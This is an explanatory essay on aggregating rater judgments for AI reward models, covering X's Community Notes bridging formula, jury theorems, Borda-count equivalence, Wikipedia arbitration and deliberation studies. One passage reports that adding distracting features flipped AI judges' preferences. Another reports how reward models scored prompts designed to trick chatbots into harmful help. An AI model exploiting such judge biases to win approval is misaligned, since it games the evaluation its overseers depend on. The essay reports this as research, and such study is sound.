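Community Notes combines an overall question with specific ones. Raters first answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether a note is helpful, then tick their reasons. The favourable reasons include good sources, clear language and a direct response to the post's claim. The unfavourable ones include unreliable sources, incorrect information, opinion or speculation, biased language and the view that the post doesn't need a note. A bare "no" would not distinguish this last reason from a factual error. According to X's public guide to the scoring, the reasons also affect the outcome, because a note needs a higher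 score to appear if many raters fault it for the same thing.

The weakness of this form is that raters give their verdict first, so their reasons may be justifications for a choice they already made. Somebody who dislikes a note's politics can tick "unreliable sources" without opening a link. Putting the specific questions first might help, but it would take longer, and volunteers can leave.

Asking jurors specific questions can also reverse a verdict. Suppose three jurors agree that a player deserves punishment only if the player used abusive language and started the quarrel.

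| Juror | Was the language abusive? | Did the player start it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Punish |
| Second | Yes | No | Pardon |
| Third | No | Yes | Pardon |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Pardon |

If the platform asks for a verdict, the jurors acquit the player by two votes to one, but if it asks the two questions and applies the rule to the majority answers, it punishes the player. This happens even though every juror has been consistent. Splitting the question gives more power to whoever writes the rule for combining the answers. An AI developer takes on that power when it sets the weights in a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer.

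### Designing the task for AI raters

The first choice is between comparing two answers and scoring each one against a rubric. Comparisons are quick, and people can often say which of two poems they prefer when they couldn't defend a score of six out of ten. But a forced choice hides cases where both answers are bad, and it may be easier to exploit. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the weaker answers in a test set and added distracting features that AI judges tend to favor. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared two answers, but in only 9% when they scored each separately. Human raters may be less easily distracted, or distracted by different things, so the gap may not be the same size for them.

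The wording changes people's answers too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of making people's choices fit the mathematical model that a developer intends to train on them. They displayed the quantities in the model, taught people to follow it, and reworded the question. All three had significant effects, so a developer can get different preferences from the same people without their values changing. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful answer containing an invented fact could therefore win under the first instruction and lose under the second.

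For stated safety rules, it is probably better to ask raters separately whether the answer breaks each rule. For tone or taste, it makes more sense to ask them to compare two answers, as long as they can also mark both as bad and give a reason. The criteria in the CoVal dataset are a fuller version of such reasons.

Raters also need enough context to catch what the Tribunal's jurors missed. For an agent, that means the record of its actions as well as its final message. It is better to leave out information that a rater could rely on instead of reading, such as which company's model wrote the answer or how earlier raters voted. Extra context only helps if raters read it. The Tribunal's one-minute minimum was hardly enough time to read the chat from five matches, and a rater whose pay depends on speed will skim a long transcript too.

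Ordinary answers belong in the queue as well. If a developer sends raters only the answers that a safety filter has flagged, the reward model is trained on few examples of harmless answers that contain alarming words, such as instructions for killing a frozen computer process. It may then learn to penalise the words themselves. A few dozen ordinary answers are enough to measure whether raters are too harsh, but changing what raters expect would take a much larger share of the queue. Nothing in the Tribunal's record indicates how large, and every ordinary answer takes rater time away from difficult ones.

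Raters should be able to skip a comparison, but the developer needs to know why they skipped. Suppose that 100 people compare two answers about tax law, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 skip. If the developer discards the skips, A wins 75% of the remaining votes, and the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores in the reward model is ln(30/10), or 1.10. Counting each skip as half a vote for each answer lowers A's share to 60% and the gap to 0.41. Discarding the skips is reasonable if the 60 people don't know tax law, and splitting them is reasonable if they read both answers carefully and found them equally good. With a single skip button, like the Tribunal's, the developer can't tell these two groups apart, so the form needs one option for "I can't judge this" and another for "these are equally good".

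## Combining the votes when jurors disagree

The League of Legends Tribunal decided cases by majority vote. The mathematical argument for majority voting goes back to 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem.

### Majority rule and shared errors

Suppose that a case has a true answer, that each juror finds it with the same probability p, that p is above 50%, and that jurors make their mistakes independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. For an odd number of jurors n, the chance of a correct majority is

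the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where k is the number of jurors who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If jurors are right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time. A jury of 31, the size of Taobao's early panels, is right about 87% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 98%. The arithmetic also works in reverse. At 40% individual accuracy, a jury of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

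The Tribunal collected 100 to 150 votes per case, so under Condorcet's conditions even mediocre jurors would have made it almost infallible. Of those conditions, independence is the one online juries are least likely to meet, because all the jurors read the same file, and a misleading file pushes most of them the same way. Suppose that jurors are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of cases, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where the scoreboard makes a weak beginner look like a saboteur. Their average accuracy is 60%, and a jury of 11 is right 74% of the time, almost as often as if the jurors were independent with the same average accuracy. But a jury of 101 is right only 80% of the time, and expanding it to 10,001 doesn't help, because a large jury already gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

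Statisticians describe the same problem with a correlation, ρ, between any two jurors' errors. The n votes are then as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. If ρ is 0.1, 100 votes are as precise as about nine independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that number above ten. An AI developer who already has several raters per comparison will therefore often gain more from a better case file, or from raters with a different background, than from more raters of the same kind.

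### Weighting jurors by reliability

Majority rule gives a careful juror and a careless one the same vote. A platform that knew each juror's accuracy could reach the right verdict more often by weighting their votes. With two equally likely answers and independent errors, the best weight for a juror who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). That is 2.20 for a juror who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% juror outvotes five 60% jurors, but not six.

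Platforms rarely know the true answers, so they can't count each juror's mistakes. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the true answers and each person's error rates together. Their example used doctors who had assessed the same patients.

1. Take the majority answer to each case as provisionally true.
2. Count how often each juror departs from it, with a separate rate for each kind of error. A juror who punishes the innocent then looks different from one who pardons the guilty.
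3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer in each case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

This works well against carelessness. People who click at random agree with nobody in particular, and their votes soon count for little.

The method works badly when disagreement follows a pattern. Suppose 80 jurors share one outlook and 20 share another. The two groups agree on half the cases and vote in opposite ways on the rest. The method starts by taking the 80's answers as true, so the 20 appear to be right half the time and get a weight of ln(1), or zero, on every case. Further rounds don't change this. If the 20 dissented on 60% of cases, their weight would be negative, and the method would count their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. The weights would be the same even if the 20 were pharmacists and the cases were about drug interactions.

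Real raters divide along group lines. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) studied judgments of whether 2,338 YouTube comments on US cable news were offensive. They compared each group's most common answers with everyone else's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independents scored 0.49, Republicans 0.39 and Democrats 0.32, but Democratic women scored only 0.09. The researchers also scored each rater's quality by agreement with other raters, making some allowance for comments that are hard to judge. A developer who removed everyone with a low quality score could still lose a point of view along with the careless work. Gold cases are a safer basis for weights because their answers don't depend on a majority of the raters, though they exist only for questions with a defensible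 answer.

### The Community Notes formula

X's fact-checking programme began with a supermajority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that a note counted as Helpful if at least 84% of its raters approved and as Not Helpful if 29% or fewer did. But contributors tended to approve of notes from their own political side, so a note could pass if enough raters from one side voted. On 28 February 2022, the company switched to bridging.

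The core of the new algorithm is a formula that predicts every rating, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, a baseline common to all ratings.
- i_u, the rater intercept, measures how generous rater u is in general.
- i_n, the note intercept, measures how much approval note n wins beyond what the other terms explain.
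- f_u and f_n, the rater factor and note factor, are positions on a scale of viewpoints. If they have the same sign, their product raises the prediction, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

The algorithm adjusts all these numbers until its predictions come close to the actual ratings, and people who judge the same notes alike end up near each other on the scale. It is given no information about the raters' politics, but when *Two Fault Lines* refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, it found that the main division was between left and right.

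To fit the formula, the algorithm minimises

the sum of (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms are penalties that pull each number towards zero unless the ratings justify a larger value, a technique called regularisation. Laprevotte (2026) points out in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. The fit therefore favours the viewpoint explanation when either a shared viewpoint or general helpfulness could explain a note's support. The note's intercept, which determines whether the note appears, reflects the support that viewpoints can't easily explain. X refits about nine million of these numbers every hour.

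Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to another. Note A appeals to 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one, while note B appeals to 65% of each.

| | Likes in the larger camp | Likes in the smaller camp | Total likes | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 | 2 | 74 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 52 | 13 | 65 | 0.50 |

A wins the total by 74 to 65. To find the intercepts, place the camps at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale, set μ to 0.15, treat all raters as equally generous and ignore the penalties for a moment. For note A, the formula then has to satisfy

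0.15 + i_n + f_n = 0.90 and 0.15 + i_n − f_n = 0.10

which gives an intercept of 0.35 and a factor of 0.40. For note B, the intercept is 0.50 and the factor is zero. X's threshold is 0.40, so B appears and A doesn't. Adding penalties of the size Laprevotte estimates, with the camps held in place, lowers the intercepts to about 0.31 and 0.44, and the result is the same.

The two equations don't include the sizes of the camps, so in this simple case bridging amounts to averaging the camps with equal weight, which gives A 50% and B 65%. This is the same correction as reweighting an unbalanced pool of raters, except that the algorithm finds the camps in the ratings, so nobody has to ask raters about their politics. A note doesn't need equal support from both sides. One that appealed to 95% of the larger camp and 45% of the smaller would average 70% and beat B.

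### Thresholds and later changes

A note appears under a post only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and its helpful ratings outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. In Bertani and colleagues' version of the algorithm, a note becomes Not Helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or below. All other notes remain at "Needs More Ratings".

X has since added several checks. According to its documentation from March 2025, X delays every note by at least 30 minutes so that more ratings can arrive. It can extend the delay to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will soon lose its Helpful status. That model's inputs include whether the ratings came in a sudden burst and how people rated other notes on the same post. The model can only delay a note, and the main formula still determines the note's status.

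X (2025) also considers the reasons raters tick. It raises the threshold a note must meet when "Incorrect" is surprisingly popular among raters who would normally be unlikely to choose it, so an accusation of error counts for more when it comes from people who rarely make it against such notes.

In late 2025, X added another model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after an initial pass by the main model. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how a published note can return to "Needs More Ratings" and disappear as new ratings arrive. X locks the status two weeks after the note is written.

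The penalties also make the threshold depend on how many people have rated a note. Laprevotte shows that for a note with k ratings,

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where r̄ is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting the baseline, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. It is as if every note started with nine extra ratings of zero. A note with an r̄ of 0.60 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note with an r̄ of 0.50 needs 36. One odd consequence is that a favourable rating can push a note back below the threshold. If the rater is generous and shares the note's viewpoint, the rating may add less than 0.40 to the total, while k still goes up by one. Under simple majority rule, an extra vote in favour never hurts.

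### Few notes, late notes

X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, according to Laprevotte's count. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one. Still, X's own team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that the daily number of Helpful notes has risen by 86% since AI writers joined in September 2025.

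Notes that do appear tend to be late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its visible note, while the average post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), puts the median at more than 15 hours, using ISD's data for the year to March 2025. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of the popular false claims in the report's sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. X said in 2024 that notes could appear in under 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’*, but the half-hour minimum introduced later makes that impossible.

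Bridging causes only part of this. Some of the delay is the time it takes to write the note, and many notes fail because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs ten ratings to become Helpful, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. *Two Fault Lines* found that 7.76% of Greek notes are published, compared with 10.85% of all notes. With the same number of ratings per note, the Greek figure would be 11.68%. Greek raters seem to agree about as often as others, but there are too few of them.

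Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 undecided notes that had failed only on the intercept. A third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Lowering X's 0.40 threshold would publish more notes, but Laprevotte proposes a rule based on precedent instead. It would publish a note if its support from each camp were at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as for five notes that X had already published, with some extra safeguards. When Laprevotte replayed X's data, the rule added 35,945 notes to those that X had published. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, and 85.8% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for X's own selection. Lowering the threshold enough to publish the same number of notes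 did worse, by about three percentage points on the notes that only one of the two methods added. The precedent rule was also faster, but only by a median of 0.9 hours. The ratings measure popularity with random users, not accuracy.

The evidence that bridging selects better notes than majority rule is thin. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the switch to bridging. The bridging algorithm reached a decision on a smaller share of notes, and contributors' ratings of one another split less cleanly into two hostile blocs, although the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators then judged 80 notes from each period. They preferred the later notes on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The programme was also growing and changing in other ways at the time, so even a clear difference would have been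 hard to attribute to the algorithm.

Other platforms adopted the approach anyway. Meta took up X's open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board, describes the same requirement that enough contributors who usually disagree find a note helpful. De la Fuente and colleagues report that about 6% of Meta's notes had been published by September 2025. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, and YouTube has tested one. Meta and TikTok have not released the algorithms they run, so outsiders can't check how closely they follow X's.

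### What a reward model does with mixed raters

AI developers usually combine votes by putting everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fitting one reward model, without choosing a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule with a long history.

Under the Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. The equivalent for an answer scored by a reward model is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer picked at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the reward model ranks answers in order of this probability. Their proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

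Suppose that 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, so A would win any head-to-head vote. The points come out differently:

- A gets 55 × 2 = 110
- B gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145
- C gets 45 × 1 = 45

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these preferences gives B a score 0.53 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters will choose B over A, when only 45% would.

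B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. But B's win depends on C being in the data. With only A and B to compare, the best-fitting gap is 0.20 in A's favour. The weaker answers a developer includes can therefore decide which of the stronger answers the model learns to write, and developers seldom choose the weaker ones with this in mind.

A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misstate their views. If A's 55 supporters pretended to like B least, A would have 110 points, C 100 and B 90, and A would win.

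Comparisons also don't show how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of its users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, scored as −1, while the other 20% need it badly, scored as +20. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, and the reward model puts that answer ahead by ln(80/20), or 1.39. The researchers proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many a developer collects. The reward model does rank answers by average benefit if disagreement is only random noise that affects every answer alike, but it may not if people differ in ways that matter for some answers and not for others.

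### Averaging, bridging and keeping the spread

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a political question, and the raters fall into two groups, the larger of which makes up 80% of them. The groups approve of the answers as follows:

| Answer | Larger group | Smaller group | Average of all raters | Midpoint of the groups | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% | 10% |
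| Balanced | 75% | 60% | 72% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Cautious | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Averaging selects the blunt answer, bridging (in this simple case, taking the midpoint) selects the balanced one, and a rule that protects the least satisfied group selects the cautious one. A developer who keeps the whole distribution of views, by storing both group columns, can choose a rule later, perhaps a different one for each subject. The model could also give different answers to different users, or describe the disagreement.

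Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a way to keep the distribution without knowing who the raters are. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The range is wide when some raters love an answer and others hate it, and narrow when everybody finds it passable. They trained the model on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, without labeling which criterion applied to each comparison.

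They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. One of the new models did so 13.4% of the time when it judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, but 32.1% of the time when it used average scores, so the improvement came from judging cautiously. The cautious version picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Because the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle people with different values.

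Bridging has had the larger field test. X's team gave one of the models behind its main AI note writer extra training on Community Notes data, and the writer also uses a model of community ratings to choose among drafts. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it produced 52% of all Helpful notes from 22% of the ratings. So developers can tune a model towards answers that win approval across camps. But the same approval was also the measure of success, and X didn't run a version tuned to average ratings for comparison. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here compares three chatbots trained on the same labels, one with the labels averaged, one with them combined by bridging and one with them kept as a full distribution. The case for bridging in AI training therefore still rests mostly on the arithmetic and on Community Notes.

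A typical AI dataset also couldn't support bridging as it stands, because it has only one judgment per comparison and so can't show whether an answer has support from two camps. X's formula relies on many people having rated the same notes, and before fitting it, X drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have given fewer than ten. A developer could buy several judgments on part of the data and record who gave them, or predict the missing judgments, as Jury Learning does for toxic comments and as Li and colleagues propose for notes. With predicted judgments, the bridging score is only as reliable as the predictions for the smallest group.

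### Bland answers and correct minorities

Critics of bridging worry that it rewards whatever offends nobody. The formula gives some protection, since an empty note that everyone rates "not helpful" gets a low intercept even though raters agree about it. Li and colleagues raise the same problem and suggest also rewarding notes that are stylistically new or that approach a claim from a different angle. That might make the writing livelier, but it wouldn't help with subjects where the camps agree on very little. De la Fuente and colleagues found that roughly half of published notes were on "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate, well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished. A chatbot can't choose which questions people ask, but it can learn to avoid the contested part when it answers.

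A more serious worry is that bridging can suppress a minority that is right. Suppose 10% of the larger camp and 90% of the smaller one like a correct note. Its intercept is 0.35, the same as note A's, so it doesn't appear. It would do even worse under majority rule, since only 26% of all raters like it. Bridging keeps the larger camp from simply outvoting the smaller one, but it can't identify cases where the smaller camp is right.

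It also protects only the minorities that the viewpoint scale can represent. *Two Fault Lines* found a second division among raters, largely independent of left and right, which it interprets as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split the political camps, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second division, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the notes furthest from neutral may be less helpful, since their intercepts were low even in a model that included the second division. But with a single scale, X's formula can't distinguish a note that one group strongly supports from one that is mildly unpopular with everyone. The paper also cites Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that scoring by consensus pushes minority raters towards the majority's view and would weight raters by demonstrated reliability.

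Defenders can reply that leaving a note unpublished does limited harm. The post stays up uncorrected, as it would have if nobody had written a note, and the notes that do appear keep the trust of both sides. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that this trust would suffer if X published many more notes on divisive subjects.

That reply is weaker for a chatbot, which usually has to give an answer. When no answer satisfies both camps, the reward model still ranks the available ones, and training pushes the chatbot towards those ranked highest. A developer could instead treat it as a warning when even the best answer scores low, and check whether the question is about facts or values. If it has a factual answer, such as whether two drugs are safe together, qualified raters or gold cases should settle it, whatever the camps prefer. If it depends on values, an answer that sets out the disagreement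 may be the most that both camps would accept.

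## Settling hard cases by discussion and appeal

A developer who wants qualified raters to settle questions of fact but leave questions of value open must first tell the two apart. Votes alone don't show why raters disagreed. Wikipedia's editors find out why they disagree through discussion, and they have built a series of procedures for it, each slower and more formal than the last.

### From the talk page to the closer

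Every Wikipedia article has a talk page where editors discuss changes. Under the site's dispute resolution policy, the quality of an argument matters more than how many people hold it, and "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight. Editors who can't agree can ask a volunteer to mediate, but *I Beg to Differ* (2021) notes that they must first show recent, extensive discussion on a talk page.

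Wikipedia editors can also open a request for comment (RfC) to put the question to the wider community. Once the discussion winds down, an uninvolved editor, called a closer, reads all of it and declares the result. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, the closer usually adds a few sentences explaining why.

Closers are supposed to weigh each argument by its strength and ignore arguments that misread policy, according to advice that Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger quotes in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*. Numbers "play a role", but closers should not just count votes. If twelve editors want to delete a sentence because it embarrasses a politician, and five show that good sources support it, the closer can side with the five. Sanger objects that this picks a winner when an encyclopedia should represent the competing views. It also gives one volunteer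 a lot of power, although editors can ask for a review of the closure at the administrators' noticeboard.

Many Wikipedia discussions never reach a resolution. In *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), Im, Zhang and colleagues collected 7,316 requests for comment from seven years and interviewed editors who often close them. Nobody had formally closed 42% of the requests, according to Campus Technology's *Predictive Model Identifies Wikipedia Arguments that Will Never Get Resolved* (2018). In 78% of those, the participants hadn't ended the discussion informally either. About 2,400 discussions, a third of the total, therefore stopped without being closed either way.

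Im and colleagues give three main reasons why requests for comment (RfCs) are abandoned: inexperienced editors had worded the question badly, experienced outsiders weren't interested, or the participants bickered too much. Reading and summarising a long quarrel is unattractive unpaid work. Software may help a little. WikiConference's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019) reports encouraging results from eight frequent closers who tried Wikum, a tool for summarising a discussion piece by piece. An abandoned RfC tends to leave the article as it was, so editors who like the existing text can gain from a discussion that exhausts everybody.

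### A case before the Arbitration Committee

Complaints about an editor's behaviour go to noticeboards, where administrators can block people. These noticeboards are usually the last resort in Wikipedias without an arbitration committee, including the Spanish Wikipedia, which dissolved its own. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (2014) reports that administrators usually decide alone. The English Wikipedia has an elected Arbitration Committee for disputes that the community has failed to settle.

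Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee hears cases in five stages. It rules on editors' conduct and leaves article content to other editors because, according to its guide for parties, arbitrators aren't subject experts. It can punish an editor for misrepresenting a source, but it can't decide what belongs in the article.

1. **Request.** An editor describes the dispute in 500 words or fewer, with "diffs", links that show exactly what an edit changed. Under Wikipedia's arbitration procedures, the case opens if votes to accept outnumber votes to decline by four, or if an absolute majority of active arbitrators accepts. At least 48 hours must have passed since the request.
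2. **Evidence.** Parties and other editors submit diffs with explanations. Wikipedia's clarification and amendment requests page gives the limits as 500 words and 50 diffs for most people, and twice that for named parties. Arbitrators may disregard anything longer.
3. **Workshop.** Parties, arbitrators and anyone else interested analyse the evidence and suggest parts of the decision.
4. **Proposed decision.** One or more arbitrators draft principles (the rules that apply), findings of fact, remedies and means of enforcement. The arbitrators vote on these elements.
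5. **Final decision.** A clerk records what passed. Remedies run from a reprimand to an indefinite ban, and editors can later ask the committee to clarify or amend them.

The committee's fifth case on Palestine–Israel articles shows the process under heavy strain. *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024) describes some of the evidence, which editors could submit until 14 December 2024. One submission analysed 12 long threads on the Zionism article's talk page and found the same people debating for months. Another found that editors' votes on renaming articles followed their views of the conflict. A third described editors who opened one RfC after another to wear down the opposition, which prolonged disputes that RfCs are meant to end.

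The decision was due on 11 January but came later that month. The committee banned eight editors, from both sides, from the topic. Their offences included repeatedly overriding one another's edits, closing debates unilaterally, making personal insults and misrepresenting sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The committee also created a new sanction that limits an editor to making at most a third of their edits in the topic over any 30 days. The arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning one editor from the whole site, Bri (2025) reports in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*. A majority then agreed on a compromise that a single vote for or against a ban would not have produced: a suspended ban, which the committee could activate quickly after a new complaint.

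### What written reasons add to a vote

When a committee publishes its reasons, an accused person can respond to them. In November 2022, the committee removed an administrator's powers because an anonymous user had harassed another editor from an internet address that the administrator had also used. The administrator offered an explanation, and 23 days later the committee accepted that somebody else was responsible and restored the powers. JPxG quotes both findings in *Ruined temples for posterity to ponder over* (2024). If the committee had published only a vote count, the administrator could have protested but could hardly have shown which inference was wrong.

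The reasons given for a decision can also settle later disputes before they become cases. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee typically takes its earlier decisions into account, according to the site's arbitration policy. It heard more than 100 cases in some early years but only four new ones in 2017, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Brown (2018). Ira Matetsky, then the committee's longest-serving member, attributed the decline to higher standards and a body of law that had built up. Similarly, a few reasoned decisions might settle a recurring disagreement among AI raters about their instructions.

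The committee still handles few cases. JPxG lists eight that closed between August 2022 and August 2023, excluding any the newsletter had already covered. In April 2026, the committee closed one case and opened another, according to Wikipedia's administrators' newsletter (2026).

### The price of discussion

Discussion is slow and favours people with time to spare. Grisel (2023), in *Canceling Disputes*, says typical disputes last months or years before they reach the committee. Thirty editors made opening statements in one case about drug prices. Some people post their statements just before the deadline so nobody can reply. One arbitrator compared the noise to "having a philosophical discussion in a middle of a riot".

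Grisel also tested whether well-connected editors receive milder sanctions, using all 524 cases decided between February 2004 and July 2020 and interviews with 28 people. Grisel measured connections by counting each editor's edits to pages about Wikipedia's policies and governance, where prominent editors spend a lot of time. The median party to a case had made 1,170 of these edits. Editors with more of them tended to receive milder sanctions, such as an admonishment instead of a ban. Formal warnings and the removal of administrators' powers were exceptions. Warnings went to editors with few such edits, and only prominent editors have administrators' powers to lose.

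People who help write the rules may break them less seriously, which could explain the correlation without favouritism. Grisel did not compare editors who had committed similar offences. The interviews are stronger evidence of favouritism because they include arbitrators, one of whom admitted giving longtime contributors more leeway. A sanctioned editor said it was easier to restrict one person than a hundred. Sanctioned editors have an obvious reason to blame the system, but this account fits the committee's official guide. The guide says arbitration aims to "break the back" of a dispute, and siding with whoever is right is not always the quickest way to do that.

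Connections may affect whether the committee takes a case at all. *Conflict and Control* examined 1,483 requests from 2004 to 2023 and found that acceptance was associated with the standing of the person who filed the request, though experienced editors may just write better requests. The sociologist Piotr Konieczny, however, concluded in 2017 that factors such as nationality, activity and experience had little effect on the committee's decisions, and that lack of time had much more.

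An AI developer can remove some of these advantages more easily than Wikipedia can. Panel members don't need to know one another's names, seniority or past record, and a developer can assign them to cases so that nobody can bring friends. But anonymity won't stop a confident or stubborn person from dominating the conversation.

### Do juries judge better after talking?

Fan and Zhang (2020) proposed juries for social media in *Digital Juries*. They built one version in which jurors voted without seeing each other's votes and another in which they deliberated, then asked the jurors what they thought of the process. Participants considered juries procedurally fairer than platforms' usual moderation, but disagreed about whether the verdicts should bind the platform or only advise it. These findings are about legitimacy and don't show whether deliberation led to better verdicts.

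The evidence on accuracy comes mainly from tasks with a right answer. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) asked crowd workers whether a sentence supported a particular claim about a person, then had workers who disagreed argue in a live chat. This raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for an earlier system that only showed people a written counter-argument. Being able to reply seems to matter, probably because a general argument often misses why a particular person went wrong.

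Small groups that discuss a question can also outperform a large crowd. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups worked separately, so a persuasive person with a bad estimate could mislead only four others.

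Discussion gives less clear results on matters of opinion. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had workers discuss an objective task and a subjective one, spotting sarcasm. Discussion improved accuracy, but whether a group could agree depended on how far apart its members had started and why. Discussion cannot resolve some disagreements because nobody has made a mistake.

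Agreement can also come from conformity. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021), Hu, Whiting and Bernstein reconvened the same juries on similar cases, changing everyone's pseudonym so that members wouldn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened their initial majorities. A developer who sees only the final verdict could mistake this effect for persuasion by evidence. Recording private votes before and after the discussion at least shows who changed their vote, and the written reasons may show why.

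### What AI developers have tried

Medical AI researchers have used panels to resolve disputed labels. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, studied the grading of eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. Three specialists graded each scan separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. When the consensus differed from the original majority, the most common reason (36% of such cases) was that the majority had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. More votes from equally hurried graders might not have corrected this error, but in a discussion one specialist could point out the microaneurysm to the others.

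The researchers tuned their model on a small set of these consensus labels and also gave it sharper images. The probability that it ranked a random scan with moderate or worse disease above one without it rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. The study doesn't separate the panel's contribution from that of the sharper images. Still, the result suggests that a developer can reserve discussion for a small, carefully labelled set and train mostly on cheaper labels.

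Other projects have asked the public to discuss the rules instead of individual examples. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. They used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote and then applies a form of bridging. In simplified form, a statement's score is the product of the groups' levels of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 10% in another scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one with 65% in both scores 0.42.

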